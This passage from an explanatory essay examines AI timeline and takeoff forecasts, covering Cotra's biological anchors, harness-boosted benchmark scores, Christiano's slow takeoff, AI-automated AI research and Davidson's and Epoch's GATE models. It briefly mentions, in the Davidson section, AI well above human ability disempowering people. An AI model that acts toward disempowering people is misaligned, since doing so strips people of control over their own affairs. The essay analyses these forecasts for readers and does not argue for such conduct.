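But a harness can give a model abilities it wouldn't otherwise have. ARC Prize also tried one called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, completed every level in a harness that Nvidia built. Engineers can keep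 improving a harness, and it isn't obvious when the result stops being the model's own ability.

Cotra's definition can accommodate this, because it concerns what happens when people use the model, and they would presumably choose the harness that worked best. The forecast is harder to adapt, because the training requirement depends on which harness she assumes. The natural choice is whatever harness researchers could build in the two to five years she allows them. Better harnesses would then count as algorithmic progress, even though they require no training computation. A model could fall short when its developer finished training it in 2030, then become transformative in 2033 because somebody had written a better harness. A forecaster who assumed the harnesses of 2030 would conclude that a larger training run was needed and predict too late a date.

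Cotra discussed a related possibility in 2020, in which training would move part of the harness into the model's parameters. The decision to sell a company, for example, might consist of many short steps of reasoning, such as judging whether the offer is good and whether the business could find more customers. Software could call a model for each step in turn until it reached a decision, and developers could then train the model to reach the same decision directly.

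Astra's scores are weak evidence about how large the effect would be in ordinary work. The games are closed-ended, always respond to the same action in the same way, and depend heavily on remembering earlier moves. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

### An economy that keeps changing

The assumption of a threshold raises a different problem. People use less capable models first, so each later model enters an economy that earlier ones have already changed. When Cotra was writing in July 2020, programmers could already use language models to complete their code. TabNine, for example, had trained its model on about two million files of code. Cotra thought such models were already a little useful for routine programming.

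Suppose developers release eight models in succession, and each raises the economic growth rate by a third. Growth goes from 3% to 4%, then to 5.3%, and reaches 30% with the eighth model. Growth is then ten times faster, but no single model has come close to causing a tenfold increase on its own.

The eighth model still counts as transformative, because Cotra measures every model against the economy of 2020, where it would have raised growth to 30%. But she didn't expect the event she describes, in which one model turns an ordinary economy into a transformed one. She argued against very low training requirements partly because they implied that growth would jump from about 3% to 30% without passing through the rates in between.

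Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers on the report, had already made a general case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence first. If the full version would be incredibly intelligent, the slightly worse one would also transform the world, and growth would be almost as fast. The same argument applies to the version before that. He called this gradual change a slow takeoff, although it means AI starts to change the world sooner.

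According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, and doubling in two takes about 41%. If he's right, a model that could double the economy of 2020 in a couple of years would probably arrive in an economy that had already been growing three times as fast as usual for years. He puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

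The weak point in his argument is the step from "slightly worse" to "almost as useful". If people still do the tasks that a model can't, automating 99% of research time instead of 90% can make research ten times faster. People who expect a fast takeoff think a bottleneck like this will keep weaker AI from being very useful until shortly before the takeoff.

Benchmarks don't settle whether AI progress is sudden, because it can look sudden on one and flat on another. In the standard harness, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra, and ARC Prize described Astra as a step change. But TNW reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on a broader index of ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Neither the benchmark nor the index measures economic growth.

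Cotra's date could still be useful if Christiano is right. When a developer finishes a model that would have transformed the economy of 2020, the economy may or may not have changed much since then. If it hasn't, the model will transform it. If it has changed so much that the model adds little, weaker AI has probably already done much of the transforming. In both cases, the change must be under way by the date AI reaches that level of ability.

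This argument has a gap, because weaker models could use up the easy gains slowly. If they raised growth from 3% to 5% for 30 years, output would end up about 78% higher than it would otherwise have been. A model that could have produced that gain within a few years if deployed in 2020 would then have much less to add, and growth might never reach 30%. Few people would compare 5% growth to the Industrial Revolution. The gap matters more for a replacement worker, since much of its effect comes from taking over existing jobs, than for an automated scientist, which could keep making discoveries at least until they became too hard to find.

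The meaning of Cotra's date therefore depends on how gradual the change is. If weaker models achieve little, the economy will still look much as it did in 2020 when the transformative model arrives, and her date is roughly when the change begins. If Christiano is right, the change begins well before her date. For example, if output doubled between 2050 and 2052, an eight-year doubling must have started by 2042. A funder who waited until developers could afford the transformative model would then have missed the years when preparation was most useful. Davidson's later framework for Open Philanthropy represents this period directly by tracking the share of tasks that AI can perform.

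Christiano's prediction also makes very early dates harder to defend. Someone who accepts it and expects world output to double during 2031 has to expect growth of about 19% a year from 2027 to 2030.

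## The lower target of automating research

In 2020, Cotra thought a transformative model could be either a replacement worker or an automated scientist. Karnofsky then focused on science and technology, and in 2022 Cotra narrowed the target to research on AI itself. A narrower target should take less computation to reach. But AI that can only do research would have to transform the economy indirectly, so the forecast depends on more causal steps.

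### Automating science

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky called his version PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and defined it as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

PASTA could be one system or many. Karnofsky imagined developers training some systems to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to check papers for errors, and "manager" systems to assign the work. Nobody would have to plan the whole collection, because companies would build each system for their own reasons until some set of them could do all the research work that used to require a person. Karnofsky thought his argument didn't depend on artificial general intelligence, because the set would only have to do research.

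He expected PASTA to be enough because he thinks a shortage of minds limits innovation. Computers already help with research, but it still depends on people, whose numbers grow slowly. PASTA could copy itself, and could also work on ways to run more copies. More ideas would then lead to more researchers, who would have more ideas. The systems wouldn't need to be cleverer than people, only as good as people at making more PASTA.

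Karnofsky read Cotra's estimates as forecasts of when PASTA would arrive. He described her method as estimating when developers could afford to train a model about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. He counted among these tasks learning science from textbooks as effectively as a student does, and then asking new questions, analysing data and writing papers.

A model that could do the hardest human tasks could presumably do science, so Cotra's date is a reasonable estimate of when PASTA would be affordable by her route. But PASTA might come sooner, because developers could assemble it from systems trained for other purposes. Karnofsky also thought weaker AI could speed up its development by earning money for larger training runs or helping researchers make computation cheaper.

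The word "all" in Karnofsky's definition matters because AI could automate only 99% of what science needs. The last 1% of tasks could take much more than 1% of the time, as clinical trials do in medicine, and delay everything else. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky called this possibility the weakest point of his argument.

### Automating AI research

Cotra lowered the target further in her 2022 update. When she wrote her report, she thought a transformative model would probably have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, and scientific research in particular. She now thought automating most machine learning research and engineering tasks would be enough, provided this made AI progress many times faster.

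Suppose researchers are ten years of work away from knowing how to train an automated scientist. If they get AI that makes their field progress ten times faster, they will need only one more year. The automated scientist would then transform the economy as Cotra described in 2020. She was still forecasting that impact, but she had moved the target to the earlier AI that speeds up research.

Her new probabilities for transformative AI were about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She expected the new figures to be volatile.

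Some readers thought Cotra's yearly probability of transformative AI arriving fell too sharply after 2040. Her forecast implies an average of 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that developers were increasing their spending quickly because it had started low, and that they couldn't keep doing so for decades. If the boom ended without transformative AI, each later year would add less computation and so less chance of success. One reader agreed that spending would eventually slow, but said Cotra would have to be quite sure this would happen around 2040 to justify such a sharp drop.

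### Why AI research might take less training

Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so Cotra expected a smaller model to be enough. She also thought the model could train on quicker feedback.

Cotra's main reason for expecting long horizons in 2020 was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Over the next two years, she saw little evidence that developers could train this ability with less compute than she had thought. She changed her mind because she came to think the first transformative models might not need it. A model that writes code and runs machine learning experiments can do a lot of useful work that closely resembles its training examples.

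Examples of programming are also plentiful, since developers can use public code, companies' internal code and even recordings of programmers' keystrokes. Cotra pointed out that finished code contains most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that produced it. Many ideas in machine learning are also small changes to a network's design or training procedure, and a model could try large numbers of them.

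She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Language models have a horizon of about one second, compared with 32 seconds for the middle of her short range. In her formula, the shorter horizon cuts the training requirement from about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP to about 10³⁰. At the pace she assumed, the requirement would be met nearly four years sooner. Someone who had been sure of a nine-hour horizon would move their date about eleven years earlier, and another four or five years earlier if the model could also be a tenth as large.

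This target may not be much lower. One reader suggested that being able to automate AI development sounded like the kind of deep, general ability that makes many others easy to acquire. Cotra disagreed. Coding models could already do a few parts of a researcher's job, and she expected later models to take over more and harder parts, perhaps quickly, without progress depending on one discovery.

Another reader accepted that AI could find many small improvements but doubted that these would lead to an automated scientist. Someone might still have to invent a much more efficient way to learn, and it is far less clear where to look for one. This objection is harder to answer because Cotra lets the first model learn inefficiently, expecting its research to produce better learners later. If that model can only make small improvements, research may speed up for a while and then slow down before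 it produces an automated scientist.

### How much of the shift the lower target explains

Cotra listed her reasons for shorter timelines roughly in order of importance, but didn't say how many years each accounted for. She put the lower target first, followed by her doubt that efficient learning was necessary and the extra weight on language models, both of which she linked to the lower target. The lower target probably explains more of the change than any other reason.

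Several of her other reasons would have shortened her timelines even if she had kept the old target. One was that she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting this brings every date forward by two or three years at the pace she assumed, and cuts the cost of an hour of the transformative model's work in 2020 from $360 to under $40.

She had also projected spending and algorithmic progress as simple trends. By 2022 she thought profitable AI would attract more investment in research, and weaker models might do some of that research. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had given that an 80% chance in 2020, so it changed her view only a little.

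At least one finding pushed Cotra's forecast later. A study known as Chinchilla suggested that a model of a given size should train on more data than she had assumed. Some readers found it strange that learning to train models more efficiently had this effect. This happened because Cotra had fixed the size of her model by comparison with the brain. If she had fixed a level of performance instead, a more efficient training method would have made the forecast earlier.

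If the price correction accounts for two or three years of the ten-year shift in her median, everything else accounts for the other seven or eight. The lower target's share of those years depends on how the other changes combine, which can't be determined from her post.

### From faster research to a transformed economy

Cotra's example, in which ten years of work takes one, assumes that research becomes ten times faster. If it becomes only twice as fast, developing the scientist takes five years, and the date for automating AI research is a poor estimate of the date of transformative AI.

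A reader of the update doubted that human labour was the main constraint on AI research. Two of the benchmark results that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple techniques and a massive amount of computation, and automating the researchers' work would not have provided more computers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a released model. If three of the ten years in Cotra's example are spent waiting for such experiments, the scientist will take at least three years to arrive, however fast the AI thinks. Better researchers might need fewer or smaller experiments, but nobody knows how much difference this would make. One study the paper discusses tried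 to measure how far labour can replace experimental computation, but its results were inconclusive.

Even with plenty of computers, the easy improvements may run out. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, reducing that process's computation to almost nothing would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the remaining parts become the bottleneck.

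Some algorithmic improvements also help mainly in very large training runs. AI researchers could discover many of these improvements and still have to wait for more chips to get much use from them.

Cotra's inference could fail even if none of these limits stopped AI research from accelerating. Better algorithms might make AI much better at work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, while its performance at messier work improved slowly. Progress on easily checked work might be enough to keep AI research accelerating, but economic growth depends mostly on the messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow self-sustaining acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, developers could automate AI research years before they had an automated scientist.

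The narrow kind could still lead to the broad one. For example, a system aimed only at improving benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. That algorithm would be the efficient learner that Cotra left for later.

### When AI progress becomes self-sustaining

AI can do a large share of AI research without making progress accelerate indefinitely, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI is enough to keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or training computation. In their simplest version, this happens if

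*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

All three quantities are elasticities, meaning the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. *r* measures how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises with research effort, *e* measures how much research effort rises with AI capabilities, and *c* measures how much AI capabilities rise with algorithmic efficiency. If the product of the three is below one, each round of improvement leads to a proportionally smaller one, and progress slows unless people add more staff or chips.

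The estimate of *r* is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both been growing about threefold a year. To estimate *c*, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of what models can do. They treated each extra point as the same proportional gain in capability, which gave a value of 6.5. The threshold for *e* is then 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

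Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on *e*, so they made a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold over the same period would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and they think even fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress probably wasn't yet self-sustaining but might become so before long.

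That conclusion depends on the assumed growth rates. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research inputs were still only tripling, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may also have been growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

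The 9% is also an average over about a year and a half. If half of the fourfold gain (a doubling) had come with the last four points, each of those points would have been worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising because each new generation of models has been more useful to researchers than the one before.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar ratio of the strength of the feedback to how quickly further progress gets harder. Above one, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. In this model, the ratio need not pass one at any particular level of ability, because it also depends on how the research is organised, including the length of each development cycle. Two companies could have equally capable models, and only one might see its progress compound. This complicates estimates of the training computation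 needed for an AI that speeds up AI research many times over, since the speed-up doesn't depend on the model alone. The ratio can also pass one before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while the ratio is still below one.

### How far AI had sped up AI research by 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

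A 26% share could mean a fairly small speed-up. If those tasks used to take 26% of researchers' time and Claude did them instantly, research would go only about 35% faster, not counting Claude's help with everything else.

Anthropic describes its pace more cautiously than one might expect from the index. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. If research effort had less than doubled over the 16 points in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the gain would be under 5% a point. That is below even the 7% threshold, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

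Staff can feel four times as productive while their company's research speeds up less than twofold. When AI makes some tasks four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup stays below twofold if the accelerated tasks originally took less than two-thirds of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June, as Claude wrote more of the code.

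All these laboratory figures are self-reported. Anthropic built the index from internal Slack messages and other records of its work, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to present Claude as useful, though its statement about not doubling the pace does little to promote Claude. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its employees have. That access could make such figures easier to check.

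Cotra's 2022 target required AI to automate most of the tasks in AI research and thereby make progress many times faster. The figures, taken at face value, show why it matters that the target includes both requirements. By August 2026 AI had a substantial role in nearly all of Anthropic's research, but the company didn't think AI had even doubled the pace.

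## Replacing one threshold with a share of tasks

A forecast with one threshold gives a single date, so it doesn't estimate how long AI will be able to do some of people's work before it can do all of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced the threshold with a share of tasks that rises as developers train AI with more computation. He extended Cotra's method to estimate how many years would pass between AI that could take over 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could take over all of them. He uses "takeoff speed" for the length of this period, where a shorter period means a faster takeoff.

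### What AI can "readily" do

The period ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. AGI may be one system or several. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. When a plumber fixes a leak, working out where the water comes from and deciding how to move the wrench are cognitive tasks, but moving the wrench isn't.

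AI can "readily" perform a task if it meets two conditions:

- It would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI could perform the task in practice.
- They could make these changes within one year if they made it one of their priorities.

Suppose an AI can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. If a firm would need three years to reorganise so that its staff produced such plans, the AI can't readily write the firm's presentations. A later AI that could work from an ordinary email could readily write them, even if its presentations were no better.

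The word "readily" therefore adds to the target some of what Cotra left out, because Davidson counts the cost of adapting the work and allows a year for it.

Both conditions concern what firms could do, whether or not they do it. If hospitals could adopt an AI within a year but wait ten, the date when AI could readily do the work stays the same. The conditions don't mention permission, so a law that keeps AI out of a job doesn't obviously prevent the AI from meeting them. Davidson therefore separates the takeoff of AI's capabilities, which he forecasts, from that of its impact. He expects the impact to come more slowly because people will be cautious, though he thinks AI well above human ability might remove the delays, either by speeding up its own deployment or by disempowering people.

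### Performing a task and automating it

*Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, says that AI could readily *automate* a task if it can readily perform the task and there is enough computation to replace everyone doing it. In the report's example, people write a billion emails a day, and AI would have to write more than a billion equally useful ones to replace them all. An AI that can write emails can't do this if there are only enough computers to run one copy. Davidson mainly reports this measure, so the target includes a number of copies as well as a level of ability.

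He leaves the cost of running AI out of his test for whether it can perform a task. When he wrote, a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second rented for $1 an hour. Matching the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would have cost about $10 an hour, and he expected prices to keep falling. But his central estimate for running AGI with 2020 algorithms is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would have cost $100 an hour. This tenfold difference hardly matters if AGI arrives in the 2040s, but it could matter if it arrives much sooner.

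Davidson acknowledges in *Takeoff speeds report* that demand could push chip prices back up and that AI might at first be very expensive to run. If AI is that expensive, he thinks it would be more meaningful to track when automating a task becomes profitable.

To turn tasks into a percentage, he weights each one by the total people earned from doing it in 2020. An hour of work paid at $50 counts twice as much as an hour paid at $25. The weights stay fixed, so tasks that people invent later don't count. Cotra similarly judged every model against the economy of 2020.

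Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so AI that could automate 20% of their tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year. A single success, such as self-driving cars, might pass a 5% threshold, while by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

### The effective FLOP gap

In Davidson's framework, the share of tasks that AI can perform depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. He borrows a picture from Hans Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape and AI as water rising over it. The height of each point is the training compute a task needs, so arithmetic lies lower than science, and the water level is the compute of the largest training run so far.

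Davidson's effective FLOP gap is the increase in training compute, measured with algorithms held fixed, needed to go from AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. His central guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, the 20% level would take 10³² FLOP of training and the 100% level 10³⁶. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

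A wider gap slows the takeoff but makes AGI arrive sooner. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, a gap of two orders of magnitude puts the 20% mark at 10³⁴ FLOP, and a gap of six puts it at 10³⁰. With the wider gap, AI can help with research while developers are still far from AGI, so it speeds up more of their progress toward it.

The one-year limit in "readily" narrows the gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with 100 basic tasks, in which each job consists of 90 of them. Handing over only part of a job is awkward, so firms can't use AI in a job at all until AI can do 80 of the job's 90 tasks. If AI masters the tasks in random order, it will have to master about 89 of the 100 before it is useful in a typical job, and it will then be only 11 tasks away from doing every job completely. If firms had decades to rearrange their work, they could use much weaker AI.

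More running computation can also make up for less training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which letting a model generate 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best improved its performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. He expects there to be enough running computation for about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time developers train it. Before then, developers could train a smaller model and use some of that computation to let it think for longer. He estimates that this could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more.

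### Crossing four orders of magnitude

According to *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's forecast assumes that the effective compute of the largest training run grows about 2.3-fold a year until spending reaches its limit. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase takes 11 years.

Davidson expects investment to rise faster than Cotra expected once people see how profitable AI could be. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, about the average pace he expects from human effort alone, the gap takes eight years to cross.

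During those eight years, however, AI will be able to do a growing share of the research that increases effective compute. Suppose that share rises evenly from 20% to 100% as developers cross the gap, and that the steps AI automates take no time. Progress would then be twice as fast when AI does half the work.

| Part of the gap | Average share AI does | Years with people alone | Years with AI's help |
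|---|---|---|---|
| First order of magnitude | 30% | 2 | 1.4 |
| Second | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Third | 70% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 90% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Whole gap | | 8 | 3.2 |

AI's help makes crossing the gap two and a half times as fast. The second half, in which the share of tasks rises from 60% to 100%, takes less than ten months.

In Davidson's simulations, automation also makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. The agreement is partly luck, because the example ignores that improvements get harder to find and that AI may do far more work on the tasks it takes over than people did. Davidson's formula for the immediate boost from automating a share *x* of the tasks runs from 1/(1 − *x*) to 1/(1 − *x*)³, depending on how many copies of the AI are working. Under this formula, automating half the tasks would make research two to eight times as fast.

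### The simulation and its results

In Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI then adds to economic output and to research on chips and algorithms, which allows a larger training run, and the cycle repeats. Investment grows slowly until AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, the point at which Davidson assumes investors "wake up". After that, the share of the world's computation going to the largest run triples each year until it reaches a limit, and spending on research also grows faster.

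Some tasks in the model require equipment rather than cognitive work, and research on algorithms needs computers for experiments. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise output only about sixfold, though they might speed up hardware research a hundredfold. He assumes that research on chips and algorithms is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in general, it may already be doing 40% of this research. The automation of AI research, Cotra's 2022 target, is therefore a stage on the way to full automation in this model.

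With his best guesses for every input, the takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. Among those that reached AGI by 2100, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043. An online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for the takeoff.

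The median is shorter than five years partly because Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. Combining a wide gap with a low compute requirement for AGI usually implies this, since it puts the 20% mark below the compute developers had already used to train models. Discarding these cases lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

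His own estimate also has a median of three years but a wider spread, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He thinks progress might come in jumps that the simulation can't represent. Progress might also be slower because developers need time to gather data and put AI to use.

Economic growth, which defined Cotra's target, is a result of the simulation. Ten years before AI can automate everything, world output doubles every 21 years at the median. Five years before, it doubles every 8.4 years, and two years before, every 2.4 years. Growth therefore reaches Cotra's tenfold standard about two years before AI can automate everything. Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high, because the simulation puts AI to work as soon as it is good enough.

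### What survives of the transformative model

The computation needed for full automation still comes from Cotra's biological anchors. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts her median for transformative AI at 10³⁵ FLOP and adds one order of magnitude because AGI is probably harder to build. Davidson also kept her thought experiment about the researchers of 2020. So the old target is now the point where the share of tasks reaches 100%, and reaching it takes ten times as much training compute.

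Davidson modeled a gradual path to full automation, but he found that takeoff speed depends more on the compute needed to train AGI than on any other input. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap between the compute needed for partial automation and for full automation. AGI would also arrive while developers were still using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they could cross much of the gap just by using more chips. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to about 2034, and the takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

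If the comparison with the brain is badly wrong, adding a share of tasks won't correct it, but it makes the date less sensitive to the error. In one comparison, Davidson raised the requirement a millionfold, from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP, and widened the gap from three orders of magnitude to six. This delayed the date by 19 years under Cotra's method but only 12 under Davidson's, because weaker AI has more time to help.

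With the same distribution of training requirements, his median is ten years earlier than Cotra's. He attributes about six years of the shift in his central scenario to help from weaker AI and about two to faster growth in spending. Letting trained models think for longer moves the date about another five years earlier, and some other changes move it later.

Davidson dropped Cotra's assumption of a single model. He thinks his framework fits a collection of systems more naturally, since the share of tasks AI can do is the same whether one system does them all or a separate system does each.

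### How GATE connects computation to tasks

Epoch AI helped build Davidson's simulation and later made its own model, GATE, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). GATE uses his gap but turns it into an explicit formula. Let *C* be the effective compute behind the most capable AI, *T* the amount needed to automate every task, *G* the gap in orders of magnitude, and *f*₀ the share of tasks already automated at the start. The automated share is

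*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (1 − log₁₀(*T*/*C*)/*G*).

This applies while *C* is within *G* orders of magnitude of *T*. Below that range the share stays at *f*₀, and above it the share is 100%. If *T* is 10³⁶ FLOP, *G* is 4 and *f*₀ is close to zero, AI can automate about a quarter of tasks at 10³³ FLOP, half at 10³⁴ and three quarters at 10³⁵.

Davidson's gap starts at 20% of tasks, while the gap in GATE's formula starts where the share first rises above *f*₀. To get 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP, as in Davidson's central case, a user of GATE has to enter a gap of five orders of magnitude. Entering Davidson's gap of four would produce a faster takeoff than he intended. *GATE* allows a looser reading, in which the lower threshold stands for 10% or 20% automation, but the formula doesn't include that adjustment.

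Each task also has a running requirement, the computation needed to do as much of it as one person does. This requirement rises steeply with the task's difficulty. If developers haven't trained a large enough model for a task, AI may still be able to do it by using more running computation. Suppose a task needs a training run of 10³¹ FLOP and the largest so far is 10³⁰. At the less favourable of the two trade-off rates that *GATE* considers plausible, AI can do the task with 100 times the minimum running computation, so the same computers replace only a hundredth as many workers. Beyond some limit, more running computation doesn't help, and AI can't do the task until developers complete a larger training run.

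In GATE, AI can therefore be capable of a task but too expensive to use for it. This is closer to how reasoning models work than a threshold that depends on training alone.

### Choosing the investment

Davidson had to guess how fast investment would grow after people recognized AI's potential. In GATE, an imaginary global planner chooses how much to invest. At every moment, the planner divides output among consumption, chips, research on chips, research on algorithms, and other capital such as factories, and divides computation between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

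The model's planner knows that AI will soon multiply output, so with the default inputs, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into developing AI. Epoch AI lists this among the model's unrealistic predictions.

*GATE* lets users switch on or strengthen several frictions:

- By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move straight to other tasks. Users can choose the opposite extreme, in which these people never work again, so the remaining tasks hold back output more.
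- Companies keep only part of the benefit of their research. Users can make the planner undervalue research to the same degree, which reduces investment in it.
- Users can make the planner unsure whether automation will stall before it reaches 100%. The planner then invests more cautiously until larger training runs settle the question.
- Expanding the supply of chips quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding it slowly, and users can make this penalty steeper.

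These frictions slow down investment or make it harder for workers to change jobs. None of them represents slow adoption, such as a firm taking five years to buy a useful system. The planner uses AI for a task as soon as AI can do it and the result is worth the computation. Epoch AI left rules that reserve certain jobs for people, such as lawyer and judge, to later versions. A user can imitate some regulation by capping the largest training run or taxing chips, but those measures restrict building AI rather than using it.

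Epoch AI states in GATE's documentation that the model's predictions are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. When it announced the model, it recommended treating the results as a qualitative picture of how AI and the economy might affect each other, rather than as precise quantitative predictions. After working with GATE, Epoch AI wrote that large accelerations in growth seemed more plausible than before, because it now thought people overrated how much slow-growing parts of the economy hold back the rest, though it still recommended only moderate confidence.

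### What the two models take as given

| | Davidson's model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for full automation | Cotra's estimates, times ten | Entered by the user |
| Gap | Davidson's judgement, 1 to 8 orders of magnitude | Entered by the user |
| Investment in AI | Assumed growth rates, faster after "wake-up" | Chosen by the planner |
| Research on chips and algorithms | People, AI and equipment | Money |
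| Time for firms to adapt | Up to a year, within the definition of "readily" | None |
| Physical work | Some tasks need machines | AI can do all human labour |

The models differ most in how AI speeds up its own development. In Davidson's model, AI takes over research tasks directly. In GATE, research progress depends on how much the planner spends, regardless of whether people or AI do the work. AI contributes by making the world richer, which leaves more to spend. An AI that could do only AI research would greatly speed up AI development in Davidson's simulation, but GATE cannot represent such a system.

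Neither model covers the automated scientist whose inventions drive growth in Cotra's 2020 account. Davidson's model includes research on chips and algorithms but not AI's effect on research in general. GATE holds all other technology constant, and the GATE paper says this may make its growth estimates too low. In both models AI raises output mainly by doing people's work, so they are better guides to Cotra's replacement worker.

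### How much evidence there is for the gap

When Davidson wrote, no AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, so nobody could measure how much more training the rest would take. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates this gap from indirect comparisons, some of which suggest a wide gap and others a narrow one.

Some of them compare AI systems. GPT-3 took about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than its predecessor, GPT-2. From using both, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from performing 20% of language tasks to performing all of them, a gap of about five orders of magnitude. He also used projections of when larger language models would solve various benchmarks, in which the hardest took four or five orders of magnitude more compute than the easiest. He subtracted one or two for better training methods and added two because real work is more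 varied than benchmarks, which again gave about five.

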